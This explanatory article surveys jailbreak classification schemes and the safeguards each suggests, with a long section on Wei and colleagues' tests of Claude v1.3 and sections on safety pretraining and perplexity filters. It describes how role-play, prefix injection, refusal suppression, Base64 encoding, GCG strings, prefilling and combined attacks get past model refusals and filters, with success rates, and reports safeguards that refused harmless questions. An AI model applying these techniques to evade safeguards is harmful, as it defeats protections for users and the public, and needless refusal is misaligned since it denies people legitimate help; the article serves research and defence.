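# How jailbreak classification schemes shape the design of safeguards against them

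## Three ways to classify jailbreaks, and the safeguard each suggests

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to refuse certain requests, such as those for malicious software or help hurting someone. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get the model to comply anyway. People were trading jailbreaks online by December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, and developers have since responded with filters, more training, and separate models that check the conversation.

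The safeguards a developer builds depend in part on how it classifies jailbreaks. One team may collect the tricks people use and look out for them. Another may ask what flaw in training lets those tricks work, and a third may ignore the tricks and watch for the harmful information.

### Safety training and filters

Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, largely from the internet. According to *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025), the model gets the core of its knowledge from this stage, along with the toxic material in the text. Later, people compare candidate answers, and developers train the model further toward the ones they prefer. This later work includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Safety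 training covers a much narrower range of material than the first stage, because software can scrape web pages but people have to produce and rank the preference data.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey or "systematization of knowledge", defines a jailbreak as follows. An attacker starts with a harmful request P that a model M would refuse, applies a transformation T, such as wrapping the request in a story, and sends T(P) instead. The attack succeeds if the response M(T(P)) fulfils P. The judge compares the response with P and ignores T(P), because the transformation may have disguised the request beyond recognition.

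Safeguards can also sit outside the model. An input filter checks the prompt before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the response before the user sees it. Either can be a simple list of forbidden phrases or a guard model, which is a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), another survey of the same type, uses "guardrails" for all such filters and for the standing instructions that developers give a model while it runs. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of three products that filter at different points. The jailbreak check in Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails checked only the question, OpenAI's moderation endpoint checked the response, and the moderation model for OpenChatKit checked both.

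### Lists of visible techniques

A pattern-level scheme classifies jailbreaks by the technique visible in the prompt, such as assigning the model a role, claiming special authority or scrambling the text. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, found no existing taxonomy, so they made one from 78 prompts that users had shared on the website Jailbreak Chat. Three of the researchers labelled the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an online guide, then met to merge and add categories until they agreed.

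The final scheme has ten patterns under three headings. Pretending changes the setting of the conversation, for example by casting the model as a character or presenting the question as a research experiment. Attention shifting changes the task, so that the model appears to be translating a passage or predicting a program's output. In privilege escalation, the user tells the model that it is running in a special mode without restrictions. One prompt could have several labels. Of the prompts collected, 97% involved pretending, 18% privilege escalation and 6% attention shifting.

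Shen and colleagues used an algorithm to group jailbreak prompts. They gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. For every pair of jailbreaks, they measured how many small edits would turn one text into the other. They linked the pairs that were similar enough and ran a community-detection algorithm on the resulting network, which found 131 clusters, nine-tenths of them with fewer than nine prompts. The researchers named the larger clusters by hand. "Basic" contains the original "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompt and its close copies, which tell ChatGPT to play a character free of its rules. "Virtualization" contains prompts that set the attack inside an imaginary machine. The clusters reflect wording more than technique, so two prompts that use the same trick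 in different words can end up in different clusters.

Lists like these suggest an input filter. Liu and colleagues observe that jailbreak prompts often follow specific patterns, and they propose detectors that would catch the prompts before they reach the model. They also propose retraining and output monitoring. But when Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts for games and interactive stories, so a filter that blocks role-play will also block many people who only want to play.

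The other difficulty is coverage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they based their scheme only on existing prompts and that there are probably other ways past the restrictions. Their list includes translation but no ciphers or other encodings, although Xu and colleagues date one of the best-known cipher attacks to 2023, the same year as the scheme.

### Accounts of the underlying weakness

Failure-mode classifications sort jailbreaks by the weakness in the model or its training that they exploit. In 2023, Alexander Wei and colleagues proposed two such weaknesses. The first is competing objectives, in which the model's objectives of following instructions and continuing text outweigh its safety training. The second is mismatched generalization, in which the model can handle kinds of input that its safety training does not cover.

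Peláez-González and colleagues rebuilt this account around the domains of text in a model's training data. Suppose every text gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for harmfulness, so that each text is a point on a plane. The pre-training text spreads over the whole plane. The preference data cover only two regions, one of answers marked helpful and one of answers marked harmful.

Competing objectives occur where the helpful and harmful patches overlap. Training both encourages and discourages an answer there, and an attacker can try to make the model favor helpfulness. Mismatched generalization occurs outside the patches, in text that safety training never covered, where the model may answer a harmful request from its pre-training alone. The taxonomy adds a third weakness, lack of robustness, for parts of the harmful patch where examples are so sparse that a small change of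 wording or a string of meaningless characters can turn a refusal into an answer. Attacks that exploit more than one weakness form a fourth category, mixed attacks.

Each region suggests a different safeguard: a better balance between helpfulness and harm in preference training, a much broader set of preference data, or training against small perturbations. This is more useful guidance than a list of tricks, if the jailbreak has been assigned to the right region. Outsiders can seldom check whether safety data for some kind of text were absent or just sparse, because most developers keep their datasets private.

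Researchers disagree about how to diagnose the same attack. One well-known attack fills a single prompt with many examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Peláez-González and colleagues class it under competing objectives and suggest extracting the examples and scoring their toxicity. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) classes it as data poisoning. *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* (Zhou, Sun and Meng) assigns it to three of its four types of vulnerability. One of these is the limited attention a model can spread over a long text, for which the paper recommends splitting the input into segments.

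These taxonomies also separate weaknesses from techniques less cleanly than their names suggest. Zhou and colleagues criticize earlier surveys for sorting attacks by surface characteristics, yet the lowest tier of their own scheme separates attacks that use translation from those that do not. Giarrusso and colleagues describe seven "mechanism-oriented" families, whose members include role play, fictional framing and misspelling. Xu and colleagues define each category by its underlying mechanism, but two of the categories are template-based attacks and attacks that take several rounds of conversation. Peláez-González and colleagues divide competing objectives into prompts that people write, prompts built from examples, and prompts that software generates.

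This is probably because annotators can read a prompt's text but cannot see the weakness it exploits. A category called "role play" helps someone building a safeguard search for role play, regardless of the heading it appears under.

### Classification by content

A content scheme classifies a jailbreak by the harmful information sought or produced, whatever the technique. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from an industry consortium, uses eleven hazard categories, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, hate, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. It classifies attacks separately by "mechanism", such as role-play or encoding, and treats the two classifications as independent, so any attack can be used for any hazard.

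The early studies of shared prompts also used content schemes, but only to write test questions. Liu and colleagues derived eight prohibited scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy, and Shen and colleagues derived thirteen. OpenAI's moderation endpoint used a content scheme as a safeguard, scoring each response against eleven categories, such as violence and hate, and flagging it if any applied. An output filter suits a content scheme well because an attacker who wants harmful information needs it to appear in the response, however strange the prompt.

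That argument holds only if the filter recognizes the information when it appears. When Shen and colleagues ran the endpoint on responses from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the average share of successful attacks fell from 69% to 59%. For the most effective prompts, it fell from 99% to 56%. The other two products reduced the average by three percentage points or less. The researchers suspect that such classifiers have gaps in their training data. In one case, the model answered a request for hate speech with usable suggestions that contained no explicit hate speech. Giarrusso and colleagues also object that labels based on harm give little warning of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, because each turn looks harmless until the harm becomes explicit late in the exchange.

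### One prompt in all three schemes

A prompt might ask the model to speak as a character who ignores all rules and to answer a question written in a simple cipher. The model has to decode the question, which is about how to make a dangerous chemical, before it can answer.

A pattern-level scheme that allows two labels would classify this prompt as role-play plus encoding. Hong and colleagues give an attack every label that applies. Xu and colleagues label each attack only by its dominant mechanism, so they would record just one of the two techniques. The list by Liu and colleagues would cover only the role-play. The obvious safeguard is a phrase filter that blocks the wording people use to set up such characters. Updating the filter takes little time or effort, but it does nothing about the cipher.

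A failure-mode account separates the same two parts but explains them differently. The character creates a conflict between the instruction to stay in role and the training to refuse, which is a case of competing objectives. The cipher exploits mismatched generalization, because the model learned to decode from its pre-training text but its safety training contained few or no encoded requests to refuse. Peláez-González and colleagues would call the combination a mixed attack. The cipher half suggests safety training on encoded text, so that the model learns to refuse a harmful request in any form, but the character half needs a separate safeguard.

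A content scheme classifies the prompt by its subject, dangerous chemicals, regardless of the character or the cipher. It suggests an output filter, which reads the answer and blocks it. If the prompt also asks for the answer in cipher, the filter has to be able to decode it. This is one reason some researchers hold that a safeguard must be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, a principle known as safety-capability parity.

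| Scheme | Where the prompt belongs | Safeguard it suggests | What could get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-level | Role-play and encoding | Phrase filter on the input | New wording |
| Failure-mode | Competing objectives and mismatched generalization | Safety training on encoded text | The role-play half, or an encoding still missing from training |
| Content | Dangerous chemicals | Output filter | An answer the filter cannot read |

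Developers don't have to follow these pairings. A developer could use the label "role-play" to write training examples instead of a filter, and Zhou and colleagues recommend this approach for attacks that imitate familiar human behaviour. For attacks that exploit gaps in the training data, they list both broader safety training and a detector for unusual input. A list of forbidden content can guide a filter on prompts as easily as one on responses.

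A guard model's instructions can also include a taxonomy of techniques. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 conversations in which students had jailbroken a small Italian model. GPT-5 identified 60 of the conversations (65.9%) as jailbreak attempts without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it. Because all 91 were attacks, the experiment doesn't show whether the taxonomy also made GPT-5 more likely to flag harmless conversations.

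### Attack success and false refusal

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful response, as judged by a stated rule. A false refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks a harmless request. If testers send 200 jailbreak prompts to a protected model and judge that 30 of the responses give the harmful information, the attack success rate is 15%. If the safeguard also blocks 20 of 1,000 harmless requests, the false refusal rate is 2%.

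A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate should be reported together with the share of harmless requests the system refuses. Even a low refusal rate can affect many users when attacks are rare. Suppose a system stops 85% of attacks and refuses 2% of harmless requests. If one request in a thousand is an attack, then out of 100,000 requests it stops 85 attacks and refuses 1,998 harmless requests, which is more than 23 for each attack stopped.

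Changes to GPT-3.5 during 2023 show why testers need both measures. Shen and colleagues found that the main families of shared jailbreaks had an attack success rate of 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version. The same harmful questions without a jailbreak succeeded about 41% of the time on both versions, so by November they worked better alone than inside a jailbreak. The November version also refused harmless questions placed inside jailbreak prompts, including a request for the sum of 1 and 1. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. OpenAI may have considered these refusals acceptable because few people put harmless questions in jailbreak prompts, but the refusals suggest that the safeguard reacted to the form of the prompt and not to the harm in the question.

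Similar effects may explain newer results. Maple and colleagues gave eight models the same 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then under eleven attacks. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have refused prompts because they looked like jailbreaks, that they may be robust to the attacks, that the automated judges may have made errors, or that the models may not have understood the transformed prompts. Hong and colleagues also found that models look safe when they cannot carry out a transformed request. When they had automated judges rescore the same responses with different information about the request, the measured success of the attacks changed.

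The choice of content categories also changes the measured success rates. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave prohibited answers in 29% of attempts with plain questions and 75% of attempts with jailbreaks. Two of their eight categories, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, had no restrictions, and every attempt in them succeeded. Excluding those two lowers the rates to 5% and 66%, which makes jailbreaks look far more powerful relative to plain questions even though the responses are the same.

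### Variants, new techniques and adaptive attacks

An attack success rate also depends on how much the test attacks differ from those the safeguard was built on. A new variant is an unseen version of a technique the safeguard was built against, such as the same role-play with another character. A new technique is a kind of attack absent from the safeguard's training data, such as a cipher for a filter trained on role-play. An attacker develops an adaptive attack against a particular safeguard, using its responses as feedback.

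Even a new variant of a known jailbreak can defeat a safeguard. Liu and colleagues compared successive versions of the DAN prompt and found that version 5.0 succeeded 93 times, while version 9.0 succeeded in all 200 attempts. They attribute the difference to OpenAI's having begun to ban the older patterns while users kept rewriting them. Shen and colleagues reworded the jailbreaks that the November version of GPT-3.5 was refusing, and the success rate of the most effective prompt rose from 48% to as much as 86%.

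A safeguard that works against new variants of a jailbreak technique responds to something those variants have in common, which a new technique may lack. For example, a classifier trained on a thousand role-play jailbreaks, each with a different invented character, will probably recognize the next one, but there is no particular reason to expect it to flag a request written in cipher.

A test on a fixed set of prompts measures how well a safeguard works on average, but an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If a safeguard stops each attempt with a probability of 90%, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An adaptive attacker can do better by learning from each refusal what to change. In their threat model, Xu and colleagues assume that even an attacker without access to the model's internals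 observes its refusals and revises the prompt.

Whether an attack counts as a variant or a new technique depends on the classification scheme. Giarrusso and colleagues group rare languages, foreign scripts, emoji and Base64 (a standard way of writing data as plain characters) under one heading, linguistic encoding. If a safeguard trained on Base64 also stops requests written in emoji, it has handled a new variant under their scheme, but a new technique under a scheme that lists the two separately. The same result can therefore seem modest or impressive depending on how broad the categories are.

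Grading a result also requires knowing which attacks the safeguard was trained on. Maple and colleagues draw their attacks from known classes and keep the exact prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them. Developers may still have trained on other examples of the same classes, and if they do not publish their safety data, an outsider cannot tell whether a model resisted a new technique or a version of one in its training data.

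## Role-play training in Claude v1.3 and the failure-mode account of 2023

In April 2023 Anthropic released Claude v1.3, which it described as "safer and less susceptible to adversarial attacks". People had by then been sharing role-play jailbreaks such as DAN for about four months, and Anthropic appeared to have trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested the model within weeks of its release. Claude resisted nearly all their role-play attacks, but for every harmful request in their main test set, at least one other method worked.

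"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" proposed the two failure modes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. It also argued for safety-capability parity and gave advice about pre-training that other groups have since tried.

### Thirty methods and three models

Wei and colleagues acted as attackers who could only type into a chat window, without access to the models' weights or training data. With one exception, they did not change the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. They tried 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, including a control that sent each request unchanged and weakened versions of some attacks for comparison. Four of the methods were popular role-play prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat. The researchers built most of the others from their two failure modes.

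The main test set had 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from those that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to look for weaknesses in their own models. The companies had used such examples to guide safety training, so the models had had ample opportunity to learn to refuse them. For a second set, the researchers had GPT-4 write requests, then removed near-duplicates and any that GPT-4 or Claude would answer without a jailbreak, which left 317. They tried only the three strongest attacks on this set and did not look at the requests until they had collected the responses, so they could not have tailored the attacks to the requests.

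The researchers labelled each response by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer to the request, or unclear (for example, when a model misread an encoded question). They did not grade the harmful answers for accuracy, so the success rates measure how often refusal failed, not how useful the answers would have been. In the set of 32, each request accounts for about three percentage points, so small differences mean little.

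### Competing objectives

An attacker can exploit competing objectives with a prompt that the model can refuse only by predicting text badly or disobeying instructions.

One such attack is prefix injection, in which the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Wei and colleagues explain its effect in two steps. The model first writes the opening because the instruction is harmless in itself, and developers penalize models for refusing harmless instructions. It is then much more likely to answer than to refuse, because refusals hardly ever follow cheerful agreement in its training text.

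To test whether the agreement mattered, the researchers replaced it with "Hello!", which doesn't agree to anything. The success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% (from seven requests to two). Claude refused every request in both versions, so the comparison is informative only for GPT-4.

A second attack, refusal suppression, gives the model style rules that forbid the usual wording of a refusal. It succeeded on 25% of requests with GPT-4 and 16% with Claude. When the researchers reversed the rules to encourage apologies and disclaimers, it never succeeded on either model. The reversed rules encourage refusals as well as removing the conflict, so this comparison is less clean than the one with "Hello!". Still, GPT-4 answered only 3% of the same requests without any attack.

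Wei and colleagues do not expect bigger models or more data to remove the conflict, because it is part of what developers train for. They point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 builds on. In outline, OpenAI trained it to maximize

R − βD + γL

Here R is the score that the model's answers receive in preference training, including the reward for refusals. D measures how far the model has moved from its earlier version, L measures how well it still predicts pre-training text, and β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. The trained model is a compromise among the three terms, and the formula doesn't give refusal priority when a prompt makes a refusal very improbable as text.

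### Mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues' main example of mismatched generalization is Base64. They think large models probably learn to read it during pre-training, and that safety examples probably contain few or no requests written in it.

In the full version of the attack, the researchers encoded the request and asked for an encoded answer. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of these requests, compared with 3% of unencoded ones. Claude gave harmful answers to 38% of the encoded requests and none of the unencoded ones.

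Neither half of the attack did much alone. On GPT-4, encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time, and encoding only the answer succeeded 6% of the time. Wei and colleagues conclude that encoding the request matters more, but this difference is one request, and on Claude the order is reversed (0% and 3%). A version with just the encoded request and no instructions supports their conclusion better, since it succeeded on 16% of requests with GPT-4.

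The mismatch is also a matter of degree. GPT-4 refused about two-thirds of the requests in the full Base64 attack, so some of its safety training carried over to Base64.

Attackers can also succeed without encoding their requests, because safety training may not have covered unusual output formats or requests buried among unrelated tasks. One attack that buried the request in this way, using ordinary English, succeeded on 44% of requests with GPT-4 and 47% with Claude, a higher rate than Base64 achieved on either model.

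### How Claude v1.3 handled role-play

The four role-play prompts from Jailbreak Chat had very different results on the three models.

| Role-play prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | Did Claude answer a harmless question in this form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 97% | 75% | 0% | No |
| Dev Mode v2 | 78% | 53% | 0% | Yes |
| Dev Mode with Rant | 97% | 50% | 9% | Yes |
| Evil Confidant | 66% | 0% | 0% | No |

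In the main text, Wei and colleagues report a 0% success rate for all role-play attacks on Claude, but their results tables show 9% (three of 32 requests) for Dev Mode with Rant. This prompt combines role-play with a variant of prefix injection, so it may have worked for a reason that training on role-play would not address.

Claude's resistance extended beyond the 32 familiar requests. The researchers tried three attacks on the 317 held-out requests, including AIM, which casts the model as an immoral character. AIM succeeded on 86% of them with GPT-4 and on none with Claude.

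Anthropic had not described Claude's safety data in enough detail to establish why Claude resisted role-play attacks. Wei and colleagues cite the company's research and documentation as evidence that Claude was trained against role-play. But six attacks that involve no role-play, including prefix injection and a request for an encyclopedia article, also had a 0% success rate against Claude. Some of these succeeded on at least half of the requests with GPT-4. Part of Claude's resistance to role-play may therefore have come from generally stronger safety training.

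Other methods worked, and the strongest combined an injected opening, rules against refusing, Base64 and constraints on style. Two of these combinations succeeded with Claude on 84% and 81% of the curated requests, and on 89% and 87% of the held-out ones. At least one of 28 attacks worked on each of the 32 curated requests. Wei and colleagues call this result an "adaptive attack", though they tried every attack on every request and counted the request as answered if any attack succeeded, without revising prompts in response to refusals.

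If Anthropic did train Claude against role-play, it was following a pattern-level classification scheme. The training seems to have worked against role-play jailbreaks, including those with requests not used in training. In the failure-mode account, however, role-play is only one way to make instructions conflict with safety, and others remained available.

The training may also have caused false refusals. As a control, the researchers put a harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn", into each attack. They write that Claude refused it under the role-play attacks, but their appendix records a failure under AIM and Evil Confidant and a correct answer under both versions of Dev Mode. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered correctly under all four. One question is not enough to estimate a false refusal rate, but Claude, too, seems to have reacted to the form of the prompt, and its failures resemble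 the refusals of harmless questions that Shen and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 later that year.

### The argument for safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues drew a more general conclusion about safeguards from the Base64 results. Their argument has five premises.

1. To stop a harmful request, a safeguard has to recognize the harm in either the request or the answer.
2. More capable models can read and write in forms that weaker models cannot handle. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear responses to 91% of the requests in the full Base64 attack and harmful answers to 3%, and it could not answer the harmless question in Base64 either. GPT-4 gave no unclear responses to the same attack.
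3. Safety training does not automatically extend to these new abilities. GPT-4 understood the encoded requests but refused far fewer of them than of the plain ones.
4. A filter that is less capable than the model will therefore miss some harm. If it cannot decode Base64, it cannot flag an encoded request or an encoded answer.
5. Developers cannot fix this by listing every such form in advance, because new abilities are hard to foresee and attackers can use the model to find them. When the researchers asked models to disguise requests in a way that the models could later undo, Claude sometimes chose Base64 without any hint.

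They conclude that future models will probably need safeguards at least about as sophisticated as the models themselves.

The comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 supports the claims about models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, looked safe against Base64 only because it could not do the task, the effect Hong and colleagues later warned about. But the models differ in more than size, and GPT-4 was safer in other respects, as all four role-play prompts worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

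Wei and colleagues tested only models, so the claim about filters had no experimental support. A developer could also reply that a simple filter doesn't need to decode Base64 if it blocks everything it can't parse. That would stop the encoded attacks, but it would also block encoded data sent for ordinary reasons, and it would not stop a harmful request hidden among harmless ones in plain English.

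A safeguard as sophisticated as the model it protects cannot be enough either, because GPT-4's refusals came from the model itself and still failed. The parity argument therefore gives at best a minimum requirement for a safeguard. A direct test would compare filters of different sizes on the same model, which was not done until later work on classifiers.

### Building values in from pre-training

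Parity mostly addresses mismatched generalization; a better filter does not resolve the conflict between objectives inside the model. For competing objectives, Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may have to build human values in from pre-training instead of adding safety afterwards, but they did not test this. In 2025 and 2026 several groups tried putting safety material into pre-training, though on models much smaller than commercial chatbots.

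In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the risks, and added essays on why harmful requests are wrong and dialogues in which an assistant refuses them. They also put a marker in harmful passages. While the finished model writes, software can estimate how likely each possible continuation is to lead to that marker and discard the half most likely to do so.

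Before any further training, the safety-pretrained model completed 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for an ordinary model. After standard safety training, the difference disappeared because all versions refused nearly everything. When the researchers then trained the models on school mathematics problems, which is known to weaken refusals, the ordinary model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained model with 8.4%.

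This is good evidence that safety material in pre-training makes refusals last longer, but weak evidence about competing objectives, because the tests used standard sets of harmful requests and no attack designed to create a conflict. Maini and colleagues also found that removing harmful text without other changes increased compliance. A model trained only on the safest documents complied with 43.8% of requests after the mathematics training. They suggest that the model had not learned how to respond to harmful material because it had never seen any.

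The follow-up by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested resistance to jailbreaks. They added the safety material from the start of pre-training, after 20% of it, after 60%, or not at all, and used only safe text until that point. They then attacked each model with GCG, a program that searches for a string of apparently meaningless characters that makes the model comply. When the models generated text in the ordinary way, the timing made no noticeable difference to the attack's success. Models that received the material after 20% or 60% resisted much better, but only when software also discarded continuations likely to lead to the marker.

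*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of Wei and colleagues' explanation. One of its attacks, prefilling, is similar to prefix injection but stronger. The attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer, so the model can't begin with a refusal. Both prefilling and GCG could still jailbreak the model that Maini and colleagues had released. The model also refused many harmless requests, although Maini and colleagues had found no such problem on a different test.

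For their own method, they split the pre-training documents into segments of up to about 100 words and inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after each one. The text ends after an unsafe verdict. They did the same to the example answers in post-training, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and refuse. If pre-training makes a model continue a harmful answer once it has begun one, this training should teach it to stop instead.

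To separate the effects of the two stages, Li and colleagues trained models with verdicts in one, both or neither. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that produced unsafe responses. The two GCG columns use different sets of requests.

| Verdicts added in | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64% | 21% | 36% |
| Pre-training only | 65% | 22% | 60% |
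| Post-training only | 18% | 5% | 7% |
| Both stages | 7% | 3% | 2% |

Adding verdicts only in pre-training did not help. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the pre-training text and the later conversations, which contained no verdicts. Adding them only in post-training brought most of the improvement, and using them in both stages cut the remaining successful attacks by roughly half or more. The results fit the idea that a model continues a harmful response because continuing is likely, since a model trained to check its output could stop after a harmful opening. But the method is closer to an output filter inside the model than to a set of values.

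In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) came closer to what Wei and colleagues had proposed. They added short first-person comments to about a tenth of the pre-training documents. In these comments, an assistant judges the text by a written list of values. They trained 3-billion-parameter models with the comments throughout pre-training, only in its last stage, in both, or not at all. All the models then had the same post-training.

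Models trained with the comments resisted jailbreaks better than those trained without them, in tests that included role-play, persuasion and attacks that another model refined in response to refusals. This did not require starting early, since models that saw the comments only in the last stage were more robust than those that saw them only during ordinary pre-training. Starting early did help models follow the written values and choose well in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. A model's values therefore appear to be separate from its resistance to jailbreaks, which may depend more on recent training.

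That distinction also limits what we can conclude from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. When asked to choose between two actions in a scenario, the model picked the misaligned one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the additions. Adding the material only near the end of pre-training produced most of this benefit, and part of the benefit remained after post-training. The main tests did not include jailbreaks.

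The case for putting safety material into pre-training is therefore stronger than it was in 2023, but the experiments do not show that it has to be there from the start. They also changed mainly the text and kept the usual order of pre-training followed by post-training. It is still unclear whether a different training objective would remove the conflict. Developers later took another approach and trained models to reason about their safety rules before answering.

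### How far the account predicts attacks

The failure-mode account helped Wei and colleagues find attacks. The jailbreaks that were most popular then had little or no effect on Claude v1.3, while combinations built from the two failure modes worked on most requests. Someone who tested only known role-play prompts might have concluded that Claude was safe.

It is harder to tell whether the account correctly explains any one successful jailbreak. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because the companies kept their models' details private. Because Base64 attacks worked, they inferred that the safety training data contained little or no Base64. But a model might instead have seen such examples and failed to learn from them, or learned to refuse them and still complied because of the other instructions in the prompt, and each of these three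 cases calls for a different remedy.

Many attacks also use both failure modes. Wei and colleagues present Base64 as their clearest case of mismatched generalization, but it worked far better when the model also had to encode its answer. They suggest that this is because the beginning of an answer influences whether the model refuses, which is also how prefix injection works. Used alone on Claude, prefix injection succeeded on 0% of requests, refusal suppression on 16% and Base64 on 38%. The three together succeeded on 66%. Testing Claude on prefix injection alone would have revealed nothing to fix, so safeguards need testing on combinations of attacks even when they stop each one separately.

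Claude's results also make the two explanations harder to separate. Wei and colleagues regard role-play as a case of competing objectives, which they say more data will not resolve. Yet Claude's training apparently made it refuse role-play almost every time, without any known change to the basic objective. Perhaps training can settle the conflict for the kinds of prompts it covers and leave it unsettled elsewhere. If so, competing objectives are also partly a problem of coverage, and the advice for the two failure modes differs less than it first appears.

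A larger experiment indicates how much any account based on training data and objectives can predict. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used 75 models that other researchers had pre-trained, three on each of 25 collections of text. The three models for each collection differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the text. Chang and colleagues safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, producing 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. They sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

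They then measured how closely the results for pairs of models agreed, prompt by prompt, where a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear match. The correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pre-training run, 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same text, and 0.779 for models from runs on different text. Which jailbreaks worked depended much more on the individual run than on the choice of text. But the choice of text explained about half of the variation in how often a model failed overall, although this estimate is imprecise.

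These results are consistent with the failure modes explaining why safety-trained models share weaknesses. Even the unrelated runs agreed fairly well, partly because nearly all the models refused the plainest requests and complied with the strongest jailbreaks. But the data and training method were not enough to predict which prompts would jailbreak a particular model.

Chang and colleagues looked for the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on each model. When two models differed only in the order of their safety examples, the same template was most effective on both in 67% of pairs. The figure fell to 27% after a new pre-training run on the same text. A developer who patches the most effective jailbreak on one model and then trains a successor will usually have to search for the most effective one again.

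## Text filters and retrained classifiers built from a few known attacks

Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, but a developer can replace the filter in front of it within days. The simplest filters detect one visible feature of known attacks, such as a string of gibberish, while others learn from examples. In 2024 a group that included researchers at Anthropic took one example of each of six attacks, used a language model to write about a thousand imitations of each, and trained a guard model on them. The guard model then blocked nearly all further attacks of the same forms and most variants of them.

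### Perplexity filters

GCG, the program that searches for strings of apparently meaningless characters, appeared in 2023. A filter can catch its prompts without examining the request, because hardly anyone writes such strings by hand.

A language model assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. For a prompt x of n tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

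where the sum runs over all n tokens. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Fluent prose scores low because each word is fairly predictable from the words before it, and gibberish scores high. Nearly 90% of GCG strings exceed 1,000, according to a measurement that Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) cite in *Breaking the Assumptions*.

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a chosen threshold. Since the score is an average over the whole prompt, ordinary text around a short odd passage can lower it. Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/20 each, followed by 20 nonsense tokens with a probability of 1/5,000 each. The nonsense alone has a perplexity of 5,000, but the whole prompt's is only about 60. A windowed filter avoids this problem by scoring short stretches separately.

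In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of filter with five small open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench, a standard test set, so the filters let all of those requests through. When they appended GCG strings to these requests, the windowed filter caught every prompt and the basic filter missed 1% of them on one model.

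The filters also flagged many harmless instructions, 6% on average for the basic filter and 9% for the windowed one. If one request in a thousand is an attack, the basic filter would block about 6,300 harmless requests in every 100,000 to stop at most 100 attacks. Jain and colleagues considered blocking so many harmless prompts untenable and suggested checking flagged prompts further instead of discarding them.

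They also tried adaptive attacks, in which the search program favored predictable text. The search programs of 2023 did this badly. With a small weight on predictability, the strings almost always passed the basic filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one, and larger weights made the attack useless. Strings of 10 tokens worked better than strings of 20. They jailbroke the models 52% of the time, and 32% of them passed the windowed filter.

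Newer programs write fluent strings, which weakens this kind of filter. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, proposed a detector that tracks how uncertain the model is about each next token and raises an alarm when the uncertainty stays unusually high. It outperformed windowed perplexity on all six models they tried. They also used it as Jain and colleagues had suggested, as a low-compute first check that decides which prompts go to a guard model. This cut the guard model's work by 17% to 22% without making detection worse.

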